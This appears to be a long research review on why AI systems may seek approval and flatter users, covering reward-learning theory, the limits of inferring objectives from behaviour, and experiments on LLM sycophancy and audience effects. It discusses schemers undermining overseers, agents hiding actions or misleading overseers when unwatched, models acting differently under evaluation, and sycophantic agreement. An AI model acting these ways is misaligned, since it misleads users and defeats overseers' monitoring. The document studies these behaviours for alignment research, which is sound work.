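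Whether this gives approval-seeking an advantage depends on the raters. Suppose half the users give 0.9 to flattery and 0.2 to honesty, and the other half do the opposite. A reviewer that always flatters earns 0.55 on average, and so does one that aims only at accuracy and is always honest. A reviewer that aims at approval and can tell the users apart earns 0.9. But if all the users prefer flattery, the reviewer that always flatters also earns 0.9, and if they all prefer honesty, so does the accurate one. Even with mixed users, a reviewer with two habits could do as well as one that aims at approval, for example by being warm to users who sound excited and blunt with users who ask for criticism.

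The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to end up wanting reward. Reward enters the update rule as a multiplier. The agent may never observe it, and the update strengthens the computation that led to the rewarded action. If an agent earns reward by picking up litter, the update probably strengthens computations about litter. For the agent to come to want reward, thoughts about reward must already have guided some of its actions, and those actions must have been rewarded.

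So training on approval doesn't automatically produce approval-seeking, but approval-seeking could still be likely. Turner's condition is easier to meet for a language model than for an agent with no prior training, because the language model's training text includes a great deal about teachers, bosses and graders and how to please them. Some tests also suggest that reward-seeking increases during training.

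Turner's argument also applies to deliberately added rewards. Hughes and colleagues note that a term like their reputation reward is mathematically the same as an ordinary adjustment to the reward, though researchers interpret it as a motive inside the agent. They suggest that players can easily learn to take turns because a cleaner leaving the river is a reliable sign that apples will soon become scarce. An agent that had learned only to go to the river when a cleaner leaves would clean at the right times without caring about its reputation.

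### Which motives training favours

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's 2025 behavioural selection model treats training as a selection process. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that training selects among cognitive patterns, the processes inside an AI system that drive its behaviour. A pattern succeeds if the actions it causes during training lead the training process to keep it, so that it still has influence after deployment.

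Training can select for several kinds of pattern. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants long-term power for some other purpose and treats being selected as a means to it. These two correspond roughly to the terminal and instrumental reward-seekers that Højmark and colleagues describe. A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims that happened to be selected for in training, such as being sycophantic to users.

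If one way of behaving scores best in training, the best pattern of each kind behaves that way, so selection can't favour one kind over another. Their behaviour can differ after deployment, for example if the reviewer's new employer stops collecting ratings. A kludge that likes warm phrases keeps producing them. A fitness-seeker looks for whatever now determines whether it is kept, and might try to interfere with that if it could. A schemer may decide that it no longer needs to please anyone and start undermining its overseers. The post treats kludges as less worrying in this respect, because aims that training fitted to familiar situations are unlikely to produce competent plans in very unfamiliar ones.

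The model therefore gives several reasons why flattery can survive training, but does not show which to expect. That may depend partly on where training starts. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested already gave extra weight to a professor's claim, so they had some of the habits a kludge would need. The follow-up post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system's reflection might change its motives, and that this could be the dominant influence. It expects motives to keep changing after deployment, once AI systems have better memory and communicate more with each other.

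### An innate reward for approval in people

People also learn from rewards, and Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, suggested in 2025 that one of those rewards is for approval. He thinks the brain has a built-in reward function that makes pain bad and food good when we are hungry. It also makes it pleasant when someone we like or admire feels good about us or what we are doing, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. He calls this part approval reward and proposes that a specific circuit deep in the brain produces it, though nobody has yet identified the neurons involved.

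On this hypothesis, the same reward makes people seek status and follow norms. People pursue prestige because being admired is rewarding, and they follow norms because it is also rewarding to do what the people they admire consider proper. Which norms they follow depends on whom they admire, so thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The reward also leads people to take credit, avoid blame and make bad news sound better than it is.

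Byrnes also thinks that imagining approval triggers a weaker form of the reward, which we feel as pride. That would explain why people follow some norms when nobody will find out, although he expects the effect to be small in some cases. A small effect would fit the behaviour of the people who played Clean Up, who cleaned much less when they were anonymous. But the experiment didn't measure pride, and they may have cleaned less because they couldn't see whether others were doing their share.

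One reader objected that approval reward can explain why people follow norms but not how they started punishing those who don't. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so nobody has a reason to punish first. Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary conflicts of interest, where people get angry at those who make their lives worse. Onlookers learn that anger at someone signals dislike of what that person did, and people can then use anger to show what they stand for. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how people come to see each other as enemies. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents a separate reward for punishing in line with the group, and by using games where agents already had selfish reasons to hit each other.

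Another reader asked why evolution would favour an innate reward for approval when a selfish planner could seek approval only where it was useful. Byrnes agreed that an ideal planner would do at least as well without the reward. He thinks people have it because they often fail to plan, especially when young. Wanting approval for its own sake keeps them on good terms with others even when they haven't worked out why that matters. He doesn't expect this reason to apply to highly capable AI, which could understand how to win approval and do so only when it served some other goal, unless developers deliberately gave it something like approval reward. He thinks it is an open question whether they should.

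### Whether to give an agent an approval term

The main argument for designing agents to seek approval is that developers can't write down every norm in advance. An agent that cares what people think can learn local customs from their reactions, and people can correct it without access to its code. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of human drivers honking at self-driving cars. In the game Clean Up, a simple reputation reward was enough to get selfish learners to maintain a resource they all needed.

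The same term would also make an agent follow bad norms and flatter anyone who likes flattery. The effect depends largely on whose approval counts. A reviewer that wants the user's approval flatters once λv is high enough. If it instead wants the approval of a well-informed overseer, who gives the honest review 0.9 and the flattering one 0.2, the honest review scores higher by 0.6 + 0.7λv, so a greater concern for approval makes the reviewer more reliably honest.

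That extra reliability disappears when the reviewer believes the overseer isn't looking. If v falls to zero, honesty's lead shrinks to the 0.6 that comes from accuracy, and a reviewer that cared only about approval would have no reason to be honest. Such an agent also has a reason to hide what it does or mislead the overseer about it.

An agent might avoid this weakness if, as in Christiano's proposal, it cared about what the overseer would think with full knowledge of its actions. It would gain nothing by hiding them from the overseer. But developers can train only on judgements that an overseer actually makes. If the overseer sees and understands everything during training, an agent that wants actual approval earns the same reward as one that does what a fully informed overseer would approve of. If the overseer sometimes makes mistakes, the agent that wants actual approval can earn more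 by exploiting them.

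## What behaviour cannot settle about a learned agent's objective

A developer who doesn't know which objective an agent has learned can try to infer it from what the agent does. Ng and Russell stated this problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The task is to find the rewards for which the observed behaviour would be the best available, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behaviour.

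The method assumes that the agent faces a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a conversation with a user who is excited about a business plan. It chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. As before, γ sets how much later rewards count, and is called the discount factor. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value of action a in state s is:

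Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on. A noisy agent follows the softmax rule with Q in place of utility. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists who study sequences of choices use essentially the same formula and face the same difficulty, that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

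Both groups want the reward because it may predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past sales can't directly show what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate a tax cut. A developer might similarly want to know what the business-plan reviewer will do when nobody rates it. But several objectives can fit everything the reviewer does now, even with unlimited observations.

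### When the grader is always right

Suppose the reviewer also answers factual questions, and a grader marks each answer. An answer scores w₁ if it is correct, plus w₂ if the grader approves of it. If the grader approves exactly the correct answers, a correct answer scores w₁ + w₂ and a wrong one scores 0. Three agents with weights (w₁, w₂) of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would therefore all score a correct answer 1 point higher than a wrong one. With a choice sensitivity μ of 1 and two possible answers, all three answer correctly 73% of the time. Statisticians call correctness and approval collinear here, because they always move together.

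One question with a mistake in the answer key is enough to distinguish the three agents. The grader approves the wrong answer to this question, so the correct answer scores w₁ and the wrong one scores w₂. The agent that puts weight only on correctness still answers correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent with equal weights and 27% for the agent that puts weight only on approval.

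This works even if μ is unknown. Suppose an agent is right 88% of the time on ordinary questions (log-odds of 2) and 73% of the time on the faulty one (log-odds of 1). Then μ(w₁ + w₂) is 2 and μ(w₁ − w₂) is 1, so approval counts a third as much as correctness. We would learn less from a strict maximiser, because it would answer the faulty question correctly whether its weights were (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.4).

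*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that what an environment can reveal about a reward depends on which differences in features the agent's available courses of action can produce. With a reliable grader, the correct answer scores higher by the same amount on both features, however many questions the agent answers. The faulty answer key adds a case where the correct answer scores higher on one feature and lower on the other.

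The agent must also know that the answer key is faulty. An approval-seeker that expects the grader to be right will give the correct answer, so some tests change what a model believes its grader rewards.

### Rewards that leave no trace

Some rewards have no effect on behaviour at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards of the form:

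γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. Adding this to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Let Φ be the user's current approval of the reviewer. The extra reward then pays the reviewer for discounted gains in approval and charges it for losses.

Suppose a conversation has two steps and γ is 0.9. The reviewer first asks either a pleasant question or one about the company's losses, then writes its review. The user's approval starts at 0.5.

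| | Pleasant question | Question about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after the question | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Extra reward for the question | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.23 |
| Extra reward for the review, discounted | 0.9 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.81 | 0.9 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.27 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The extra reward adds up to the same total whichever question the reviewer asks, so it can't influence that choice. A reviewer rewarded whenever the user's opinion of it improves can therefore act exactly like one that is indifferent to that opinion.

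This holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and the extra reward uses the agent's own discount factor. The potential must also be zero once the conversation has ended, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) specifies, so that the reviewer gives back any approval it has gained. If the reviewer could keep the approval that its review leaves behind, which is 0.9 for flattery and 0.2 for honesty, flattery would add 0.81 × 0.7, or 0.57, to the total. That is slightly more than the 0.54 it loses in discounted accuracy, so the reviewer would flatter. A strong enough wish to leave the user with a high opinion therefore shows up in behaviour.

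Noisy choices reveal how strongly an agent prefers one action to another, but they don't remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that, for a softmax agent with μ at 1, an analyst can pick any function v of the state and construct a reward that produces exactly the observed policy:

r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

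With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and stresses that richer data from the same setting doesn't help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions, where rewards in situations the agent never meets are also undetermined.

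Skalse and colleagues find that behaviour also leaves the reward ambiguous when it can depend on what happens after an action. Suppose a flattering review earns thanks half the time and silence otherwise. A reward of 1 for thanks and 0 for silence gives flattery an expected reward of 0.5, but so does a reward of 0 for thanks and 1 for silence. If users start to thank the reviewer 90% of the time, flattery's expected reward becomes 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. The ambiguity disappears if honest reviews earn thanks at a different rate and the analyst can assume that thanks are worth the same after any review.

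### A different goal, badly pursued

Everything so far assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's skills and biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always some planner that turns that reward into that policy.

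One reviewer wants only the user's approval, which is 0.9 for a flattering review and 0.2 for an honest one. With μ at 1, it flatters 67% of the time. A second reviewer wants only to be accurate, but it mistakes what the user would like to hear for the truth. It therefore rates the flattering review's accuracy at 0.9 and the honest review's at 0.2, and it also flatters 67% of the time. If the next user prefers bluntness, both reviewers become blunt.

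Making the review private may not reveal whether an agent seeks approval or seeks accuracy but is biased towards favourable judgements. If the excessive praise stops, the agent may have been seeking approval, but it may instead have a bias that operates only when somebody will read the review. For any set of tests, some planner would make an accuracy-seeking agent act like an approval-seeking one in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing the agent in more environments may not resolve this kind of ambiguity.

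Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the objective either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Any pair that produces the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. One of the simplest pairs has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that carries out the policy. Negating the reward in a sensible pair and making the planner minimise it also adds little to the program's length. Describing a reviewer as hating approval and always picking the option it likes least is therefore about as simple as describing it as competently seeking approval. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and they acknowledge that it fails in contrived ones.

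They think the solution is to assume something about the agent that its behaviour can't establish. People do this constantly, and often agree about when someone is being irrational. An analyst might assume, for example, that the reviewer judges a plan equally well whoever is asking. If it then tells an outside investor that the plan will fail but tells the user otherwise, wishful thinking is an unlikely reason for what it told the user. Such assumptions can be wrong, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that nobody can realistically eliminate both the ambiguity and these errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

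### While approval still pays

Even in competent agents, terminal and instrumental approval-seeking can lead to the same choices. Suppose one reviewer values approval at 0.8 for its own sake. A second reviewer places no value on approval itself, but approval raises its chance of staying in service from 50% to 90%, and staying is worth 2.5 from the next step onwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, approval is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.8 to this reviewer too. Both reviewers assign the same Q to every action, so they make the same choices.

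Cao and colleagues see this as the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour depends on Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of the states that follow. The two reviewers diverge once approval no longer leads to later reward. If the operator has already decided to retire both, and both know it, approval is still worth 0.8 to the first and nothing to the second.

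### Observing the agent under different conditions

Changing the discount factor would also separate these reviewers. If γ fell from 0.8 to 0.4, approval would still be worth 0.8 to the reviewer that wants it for its own sake, but only 0.4 to the other. The change would also reveal the hidden reward for gains in approval. The extra rewards in the table were calculated with a γ of 0.9. If a reviewer with a γ of 0.5 received them, they would total 0.31 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.14 for the pleasant question and −0.23 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.38 for the question about losses, so the totals would no longer be equal.

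Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two softmax agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities usually determine that reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. The unknowns are each agent's values for the states, and each combination of state and action supplies an equation, so 10 states and 3 actions give 30 equations for 20 unknowns. The equations must also differ enough from each other, which requires actions to have sufficiently varied effects. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two or three agents, including two in the same environment with different discount factors.

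These conditions are hard to meet with a language model. Developers can't simply reset the discount factor of a trained model. They could train two models with different discount factors, but the models might then learn different objectives, and the theorem requires the same objective. It is easier to change what approval leads to, for example by telling the reviewer that ratings no longer affect whether it stays in service. This changes the reviewer's behaviour only if it believes the message.

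An analyst can also ask the agent to compare short sequences of events. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons fully determine the reward for every event that can happen, if the choices follow the softmax rule exactly and the analyst has unlimited data. But the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested didn't write better essays to obtain the outcomes they preferred, even though their preferences between outcomes were consistent. So a reward that fits a model's comparisons may not be the one that guides its other work.

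Researchers can also restrict which rewards they consider. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for sparse rewards, where most entries are zero, or for rewards with a simple matrix structure. Assuming sparsity could be reasonable for a robot that earns a reward only at its destination. Nobody knows whether a trained language model's objective is sparse, so a sparse reward without an approval term would be weak evidence that the model doesn't seek approval.

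All these results assume that the agent follows the same policy whether or not someone is collecting data on it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can recognise an evaluation violates this assumption. If the reviewer is honest whenever it suspects a test, the tests identify at most the objective that explains its honesty during tests.

### Predicting choices without recovering the objective

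A developer may not need the full objective. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all predict the same answers to new questions as long as the grader is always right. A developer who only wants to predict those answers doesn't need to know which weights are correct.

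Some recent research has adopted such narrower aims. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that preserves how players respond to each other, rather than the exact reward. *IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human ratings. It trains a separate network to tell the trained model's response apart from several responses the model gave before that training. The network's scores are meant to explain how training changed the model's behaviour. The paper acknowledges that other rewards could produce the same policy, so a high score for flattery would show that training had encouraged flattery but would not establish the model's objective.

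Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask which of an agent's possible actions an analyst can rule out in a new environment. They assume that the agent maximises a known measure of success and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where the analyst observed it. The analyst does not know the agent's beliefs about other environments.

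Suppose the reviewer wants good ratings, and 90% of users have chosen to read a notice saying that reviews may be blunt. Among them, honesty earns a good rating 90% of the time and flattery 20%. The platform now shows everyone the notice. The reviewer might believe that the other 10% of users will react quite differently, since they skipped it before. In the worst case for honesty, they all reward flattery and punish honesty. Honesty then earns a good rating from 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of all users, and flattery from 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 28%. Honesty still does better, so the analyst can rule out flattery whatever the reviewer believes about the other 10%. If only 40% of users had read the notice before, the worst case would be 36% for honesty and 68% for flattery, and the analyst could rule out neither.

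This calculation takes the objective as given, which is a serious limitation when the objective is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for the measured success. If nothing connects the proxy to the ratings, the analyst can't rule out any action. But suppose that, among users who had read the notice, the reviewer achieves its real aim in at least 90% of the cases with a good rating and at most 10% of those with a bad one. Since 90% of users had read the notice, honesty then achieves that aim at least 73% of the time and flattery at most 35%, so the analyst can still rule out flattery without knowing exactly what the aim is.

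However, the new conditions have to be specific. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something about its environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any action. Asking how the reviewer will behave "after deployment" leaves the change almost as unspecified. A developer can at least work out which observations would help if the question is whether the reviewer will flatter users who can't rate it, or users who have read a notice.

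## Changing the audience and the user's opinion: tests on language models

The two simplest tests for approval-seeking in a language model each change one thing in the prompt. A researcher can keep the task the same and change who will supposedly see the answer, or keep the facts the same and change what the user thinks of them. The model can take both versions of a test in separate conversations and, unlike a person, won't remember one while taking the other.

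### Changing the audience

The first test copies the public and private conditions used in experiments on people. The researcher writes two prompts that differ only in a notice about who will see the model's choice, runs each many times, and compares how often the model does what the audience would approve of.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each scores 3; if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other scores 0, so a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

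Before choosing, the model saw its opponent's recent choices and public score, which ranged from −5 to +5. In half of the 1,000 trials, the model also saw a notice that future opponents would see its choice, and that cooperating would add 1 to its public score while defecting would subtract 1. In the other half, it saw a notice that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded.

The five models were open and small, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. Making choices public raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in the three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It raised cooperation by 3.9 points in the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, though at some opponent scores they cooperated more in private. Jung and colleagues give no confidence interval for either figure. If each figure compares 500 public choices with 500 private ones, chance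 could easily produce a gap of 3.9 points but is unlikely to produce one of 11.6.

Jung and colleagues call this effect image concern, but a good public score is also useful to a player who only wants points. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones. Cooperating instead of defecting leaves the player's public score 2 points higher. If future opponents react in the same way, and their cooperation rises steadily with the player's score, each would be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The player would then gain 0.4 to 0.5 points per future opponent, but lose 1 or 2 points by cooperating now. A player with no interest in anyone's opinion should therefore cooperate in public if it expects to meet about five more opponents, and in some cases if it expects only two.

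The notices also differed in that only the public one stated that cooperation earns +1 and defection −1, so it indicated both who would see the model's choice and which choice counts as good.

A better design would state the scoring rule in every prompt and separately vary whether anyone sees the choice and whether it has consequences. The table shows how three kinds of player should behave compared with a player whose choice is unseen and has no consequences.

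| What the notice says | Wants only points | Wants the observer's approval | Habitually cooperates when watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gives cooperators better opponents later, and nobody sees the choice | Cooperates more | No change | No change |
| An observer who admires cooperation sees the choice, and nothing follows | No change | Cooperates more | Cooperates more |
| An observer who admires hard bargaining sees the choice, and nothing follows | No change | Cooperates less | Cooperates more |

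The researcher should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what each notice means for the player, because a model that misunderstood a notice would otherwise look indifferent to it.

The order in which the actions are listed needs checking too. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran several classic games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, on twelve open models. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, five times the effect of publicity on the reasoning models in *SODE*. If both notices use the same order, order alone can't create a difference between them, but it can push cooperation so close to 0% or 100% that an audience has little room to change it.

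### Watching a debate

A more open-ended task can show whether an audience affects how a model writes. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. They ran 100 ten-round debates, 20 under each of five notices about who was observing. They divided the number of different words by the total number of words and measured how much this ratio rose between the first round and the last.

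The ratio rose by 24.9% when university researchers were supposedly monitoring and evaluating the debate, and by 24.2% when the notice mentioned monitoring but no university. It rose by 22.2% with an automated auditor, 20.6% with no monitoring, and 17.7% when researchers were the audience but weren't evaluating. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the highest and lowest figures differed significantly. The study therefore doesn't establish that monitoring changes the ratio, or that human observers affect it more than automated ones. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo nevertheless treat the intermediate figure for the automated auditor as partial evidence that human observers have a larger effect.

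The reported averages for the four notices used in two separate runs differed by only 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 percentage points. But individual debates varied so much that averages over 20 debates should usually differ by one or two points, so the close agreement is puzzling and makes the replication less reassuring.

Message length gave a clearer result. Messages averaged 1,239 characters when researchers were the audience without monitoring, and between 1,198 and 1,208 under the other notices. This suggests that the notice affected the writing, but the study gives no evidence that the supposed researchers would have preferred longer messages or a wider vocabulary. Testing for approval-seeking requires knowing what the audience approves of and checking whether the model's behaviour shifts towards it.

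Shapira and colleagues come closer to this in another part of their study of false claims, where they always attributed the claim to the user and changed who would see the model's answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both cases, although separate checks indicated that the models understood these notices and could act on them when they mattered.

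This is evidence that the models weren't agreeing just to get a good reaction from the user. It doesn't rule out that they wanted the grader's approval, since the grader was present in one version and the models were told in both versions that the score depended only on correctness. It also doesn't show how they would behave when praising someone's work, where there is no answer key.

### Changing the user's opinion

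In the second test, the business-plan reviewer gets the same plan from a user who loves it, from one who dislikes it and from one who gives no opinion. If its verdict follows the user's opinion, that opinion must be affecting it somehow, because the plan hasn't changed.

Research on this kind of behaviour predates the current models. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters favour responses that affirm the user.

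In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. They compared eleven models' responses with human judgements and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure seems to be an average of results from three sets of prompts, expressed in percentage points:

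- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen posts where the community's verdict went against the poster.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

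The Reddit result shows that the models often disagreed with the community, but not that they favoured the person asking. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), each model had to choose between two verdicts on these posts, so a model that chose at random would have sided with the poster 50% of the time. To detect favouritism, researchers also need the same disputes told by the other person. A model that favours the user will back whoever is telling the story, whereas one that merely has different standards from Reddit will back the same person in both versions.

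The other two rates leave out responses that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The typical model contributed 885 responses on general advice and 1,432 on harmful actions. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when they count the ambiguous responses in other ways. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may have different rates.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants who received affirmation felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated affirming responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return for advice.

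These experiments are good evidence that users reward affirmation, but they can't show what a model's objective is, because the researchers' instructions determined whether it affirmed users. The experiments also compared affirmation with disapproval, so participants may partly have been reacting to criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing an affirming AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, with the same instructions on tone for both.

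Changing the user's opinion by degrees gives a more precise measure than comparing two rates. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) estimates how strongly a model's expressed confidence in a claim follows the user's. It gives each claim its own baseline, so a model doesn't look sycophantic just because it agrees with popular opinions. If the reviewer puts a plan's chance of success at 40% for a user who seems 10% confident, and at 60% for a user who seems 90% confident, its estimate rises 20 points as the user's confidence rises 80, a slope of 0.25. A reviewer that praises every plan equally may be a poor one, but its slope is zero because its estimates don't follow the user's opinion.

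### Whose opinion it is

A slope of 0.25 might still be reasonable if confident users tend to know something about the question. One control is to attribute the same opinion to a third party whose approval the model has no reason to seek. If that opinion has just as much influence, a wish to please the user isn't needed to explain the effect.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did this with three kinds of question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a particular culture. They asked models for a probability first with no opinion mentioned, then with the opinion of a person given a random first name, and then with the user's opinion. The table shows the shifts in log-odds for four of the models when each gave a single direct estimate.

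| Model | Shift from the third party's opinion | Additional shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |

For GPT-4o-mini, most of the shift already appeared when the opinion was a third party's. The user's opinion added only 0.075, which would raise a probability of 50% to 52%. For the small Llama model, the third party's opinion had little effect, while the additional shift from the user's opinion would raise 50% to 65%. Comparing only the first prompt with the last would have made both models look sycophantic without revealing this difference.

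However, the additional shift isn't a pure measure of approval-seeking, because a model may reasonably assume that users know more about their own questions than a stranger does. Atwell and colleagues also expected that mentioning only one outside opinion would hint that the user shared it. If it does, some of the third party's apparent influence could be sycophancy too.

Another test is to vary how credible the user is. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when a user simply stated a wrong belief, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. They agreed almost as often with users who described themselves as beginners as with those who claimed to be advanced, with differences of at most 4.4% for any model. A model that treated opinions as evidence should have agreed more with the users who claimed to be advanced. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, however, models followed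 a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. Models may give less weight to claimed expertise than to a track record, but the two studies also used different models.

A low rate of agreement with users isn't necessarily a good sign either. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic on the user's suggestions alone, but it also distinguished less between the user and the more credible source, with a gap of about 0.3 in log-odds compared with 2.6 for Sonnet 5.

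Shapira and colleagues also took two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and in each set to zero 1,000 weights, a tiny share of the total, that were important for giving in to users but not for ordinary answers. The models then gave in less, but they also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when those sources were right. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. These results support the idea that agreement with a mistaken user partly relies on a general ability to learn from the prompt.

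They found no consistent evidence of such a link for overly positive feedback on people's work or for excessive validation of their moral views. So deference may not explain why the business-plan reviewer flatters, even if it explains most agreement on factual questions.

### How much an opinion should count

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a user's opinion should change a model's estimate. Suppose the reviewer gives a plan a 20% chance of success before taking the founder's opinion into account. It also estimates that 90% of founders with good plans are confident, as are 60% of founders with bad ones. A confident founder is then 1.5 times as likely if the plan is good, so the odds of success should rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. If the reviewer's estimate rises to 60% instead, its log-odds have risen by 1.79, when the founder's confidence justified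 a rise of only 0.41.

The excess could come from a wish to please or from poor reasoning about probability. Atwell and colleagues tested this by asking models for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule and comparing the rule's result with the models' final estimates. Even when the prompt mentioned no one's opinion, the typical error ranged from 0.20 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Adding the user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already reacted too strongly to the other evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had reacted too weakly, because the opinion happened to push the estimate in the right direction. A model can therefore become more accurate by this standard while following the user more.

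Their calculation also gives the user's opinion no value as evidence, because the Bayesian answer depends only on the other facts in the prompt. That is too strict when the user is a founder who knows the market. A researcher could address this by asking the model how likely such a user would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false, as in the example above.

### Making agreement costly

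A penalty for wrong answers can distinguish a model that agrees with the user because the user is probably right from one that agrees to please them. Suppose a model gains 1 from pleasing the user and loses c for a wrong answer. The question has two possible answers, and the model assigns a 30% probability to the user's. Agreeing has an expected value of 1 − 0.7c and disagreeing has one of −0.3c, so the model agrees only if c is below 2.5. A model whose only objective is accuracy, and which assigns a 60% probability to the user's answer, agrees whatever the penalty. A model that agrees out of habit may also agree whatever the penalty.

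The audience test by Shapira and colleagues included something like this penalty, because the models were told in both versions that only correctness counted. They still followed the user's mistaken belief. This fits belief or habit better than humouring, unless the models gave more weight to pleasing the user than to their score. Raising the penalty in steps would help to distinguish these explanations. If agreement fell only when the penalty became large, the models must already have been able to give the better answer when the penalty was small.

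### Habits, instructions and suspicion

Imitation is harder to rule out, since language models' training data describes many of the situations that researchers put them in. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most familiar experiments in social science, and a model might cooperate in public because it is imitating how people behave in such experiments.

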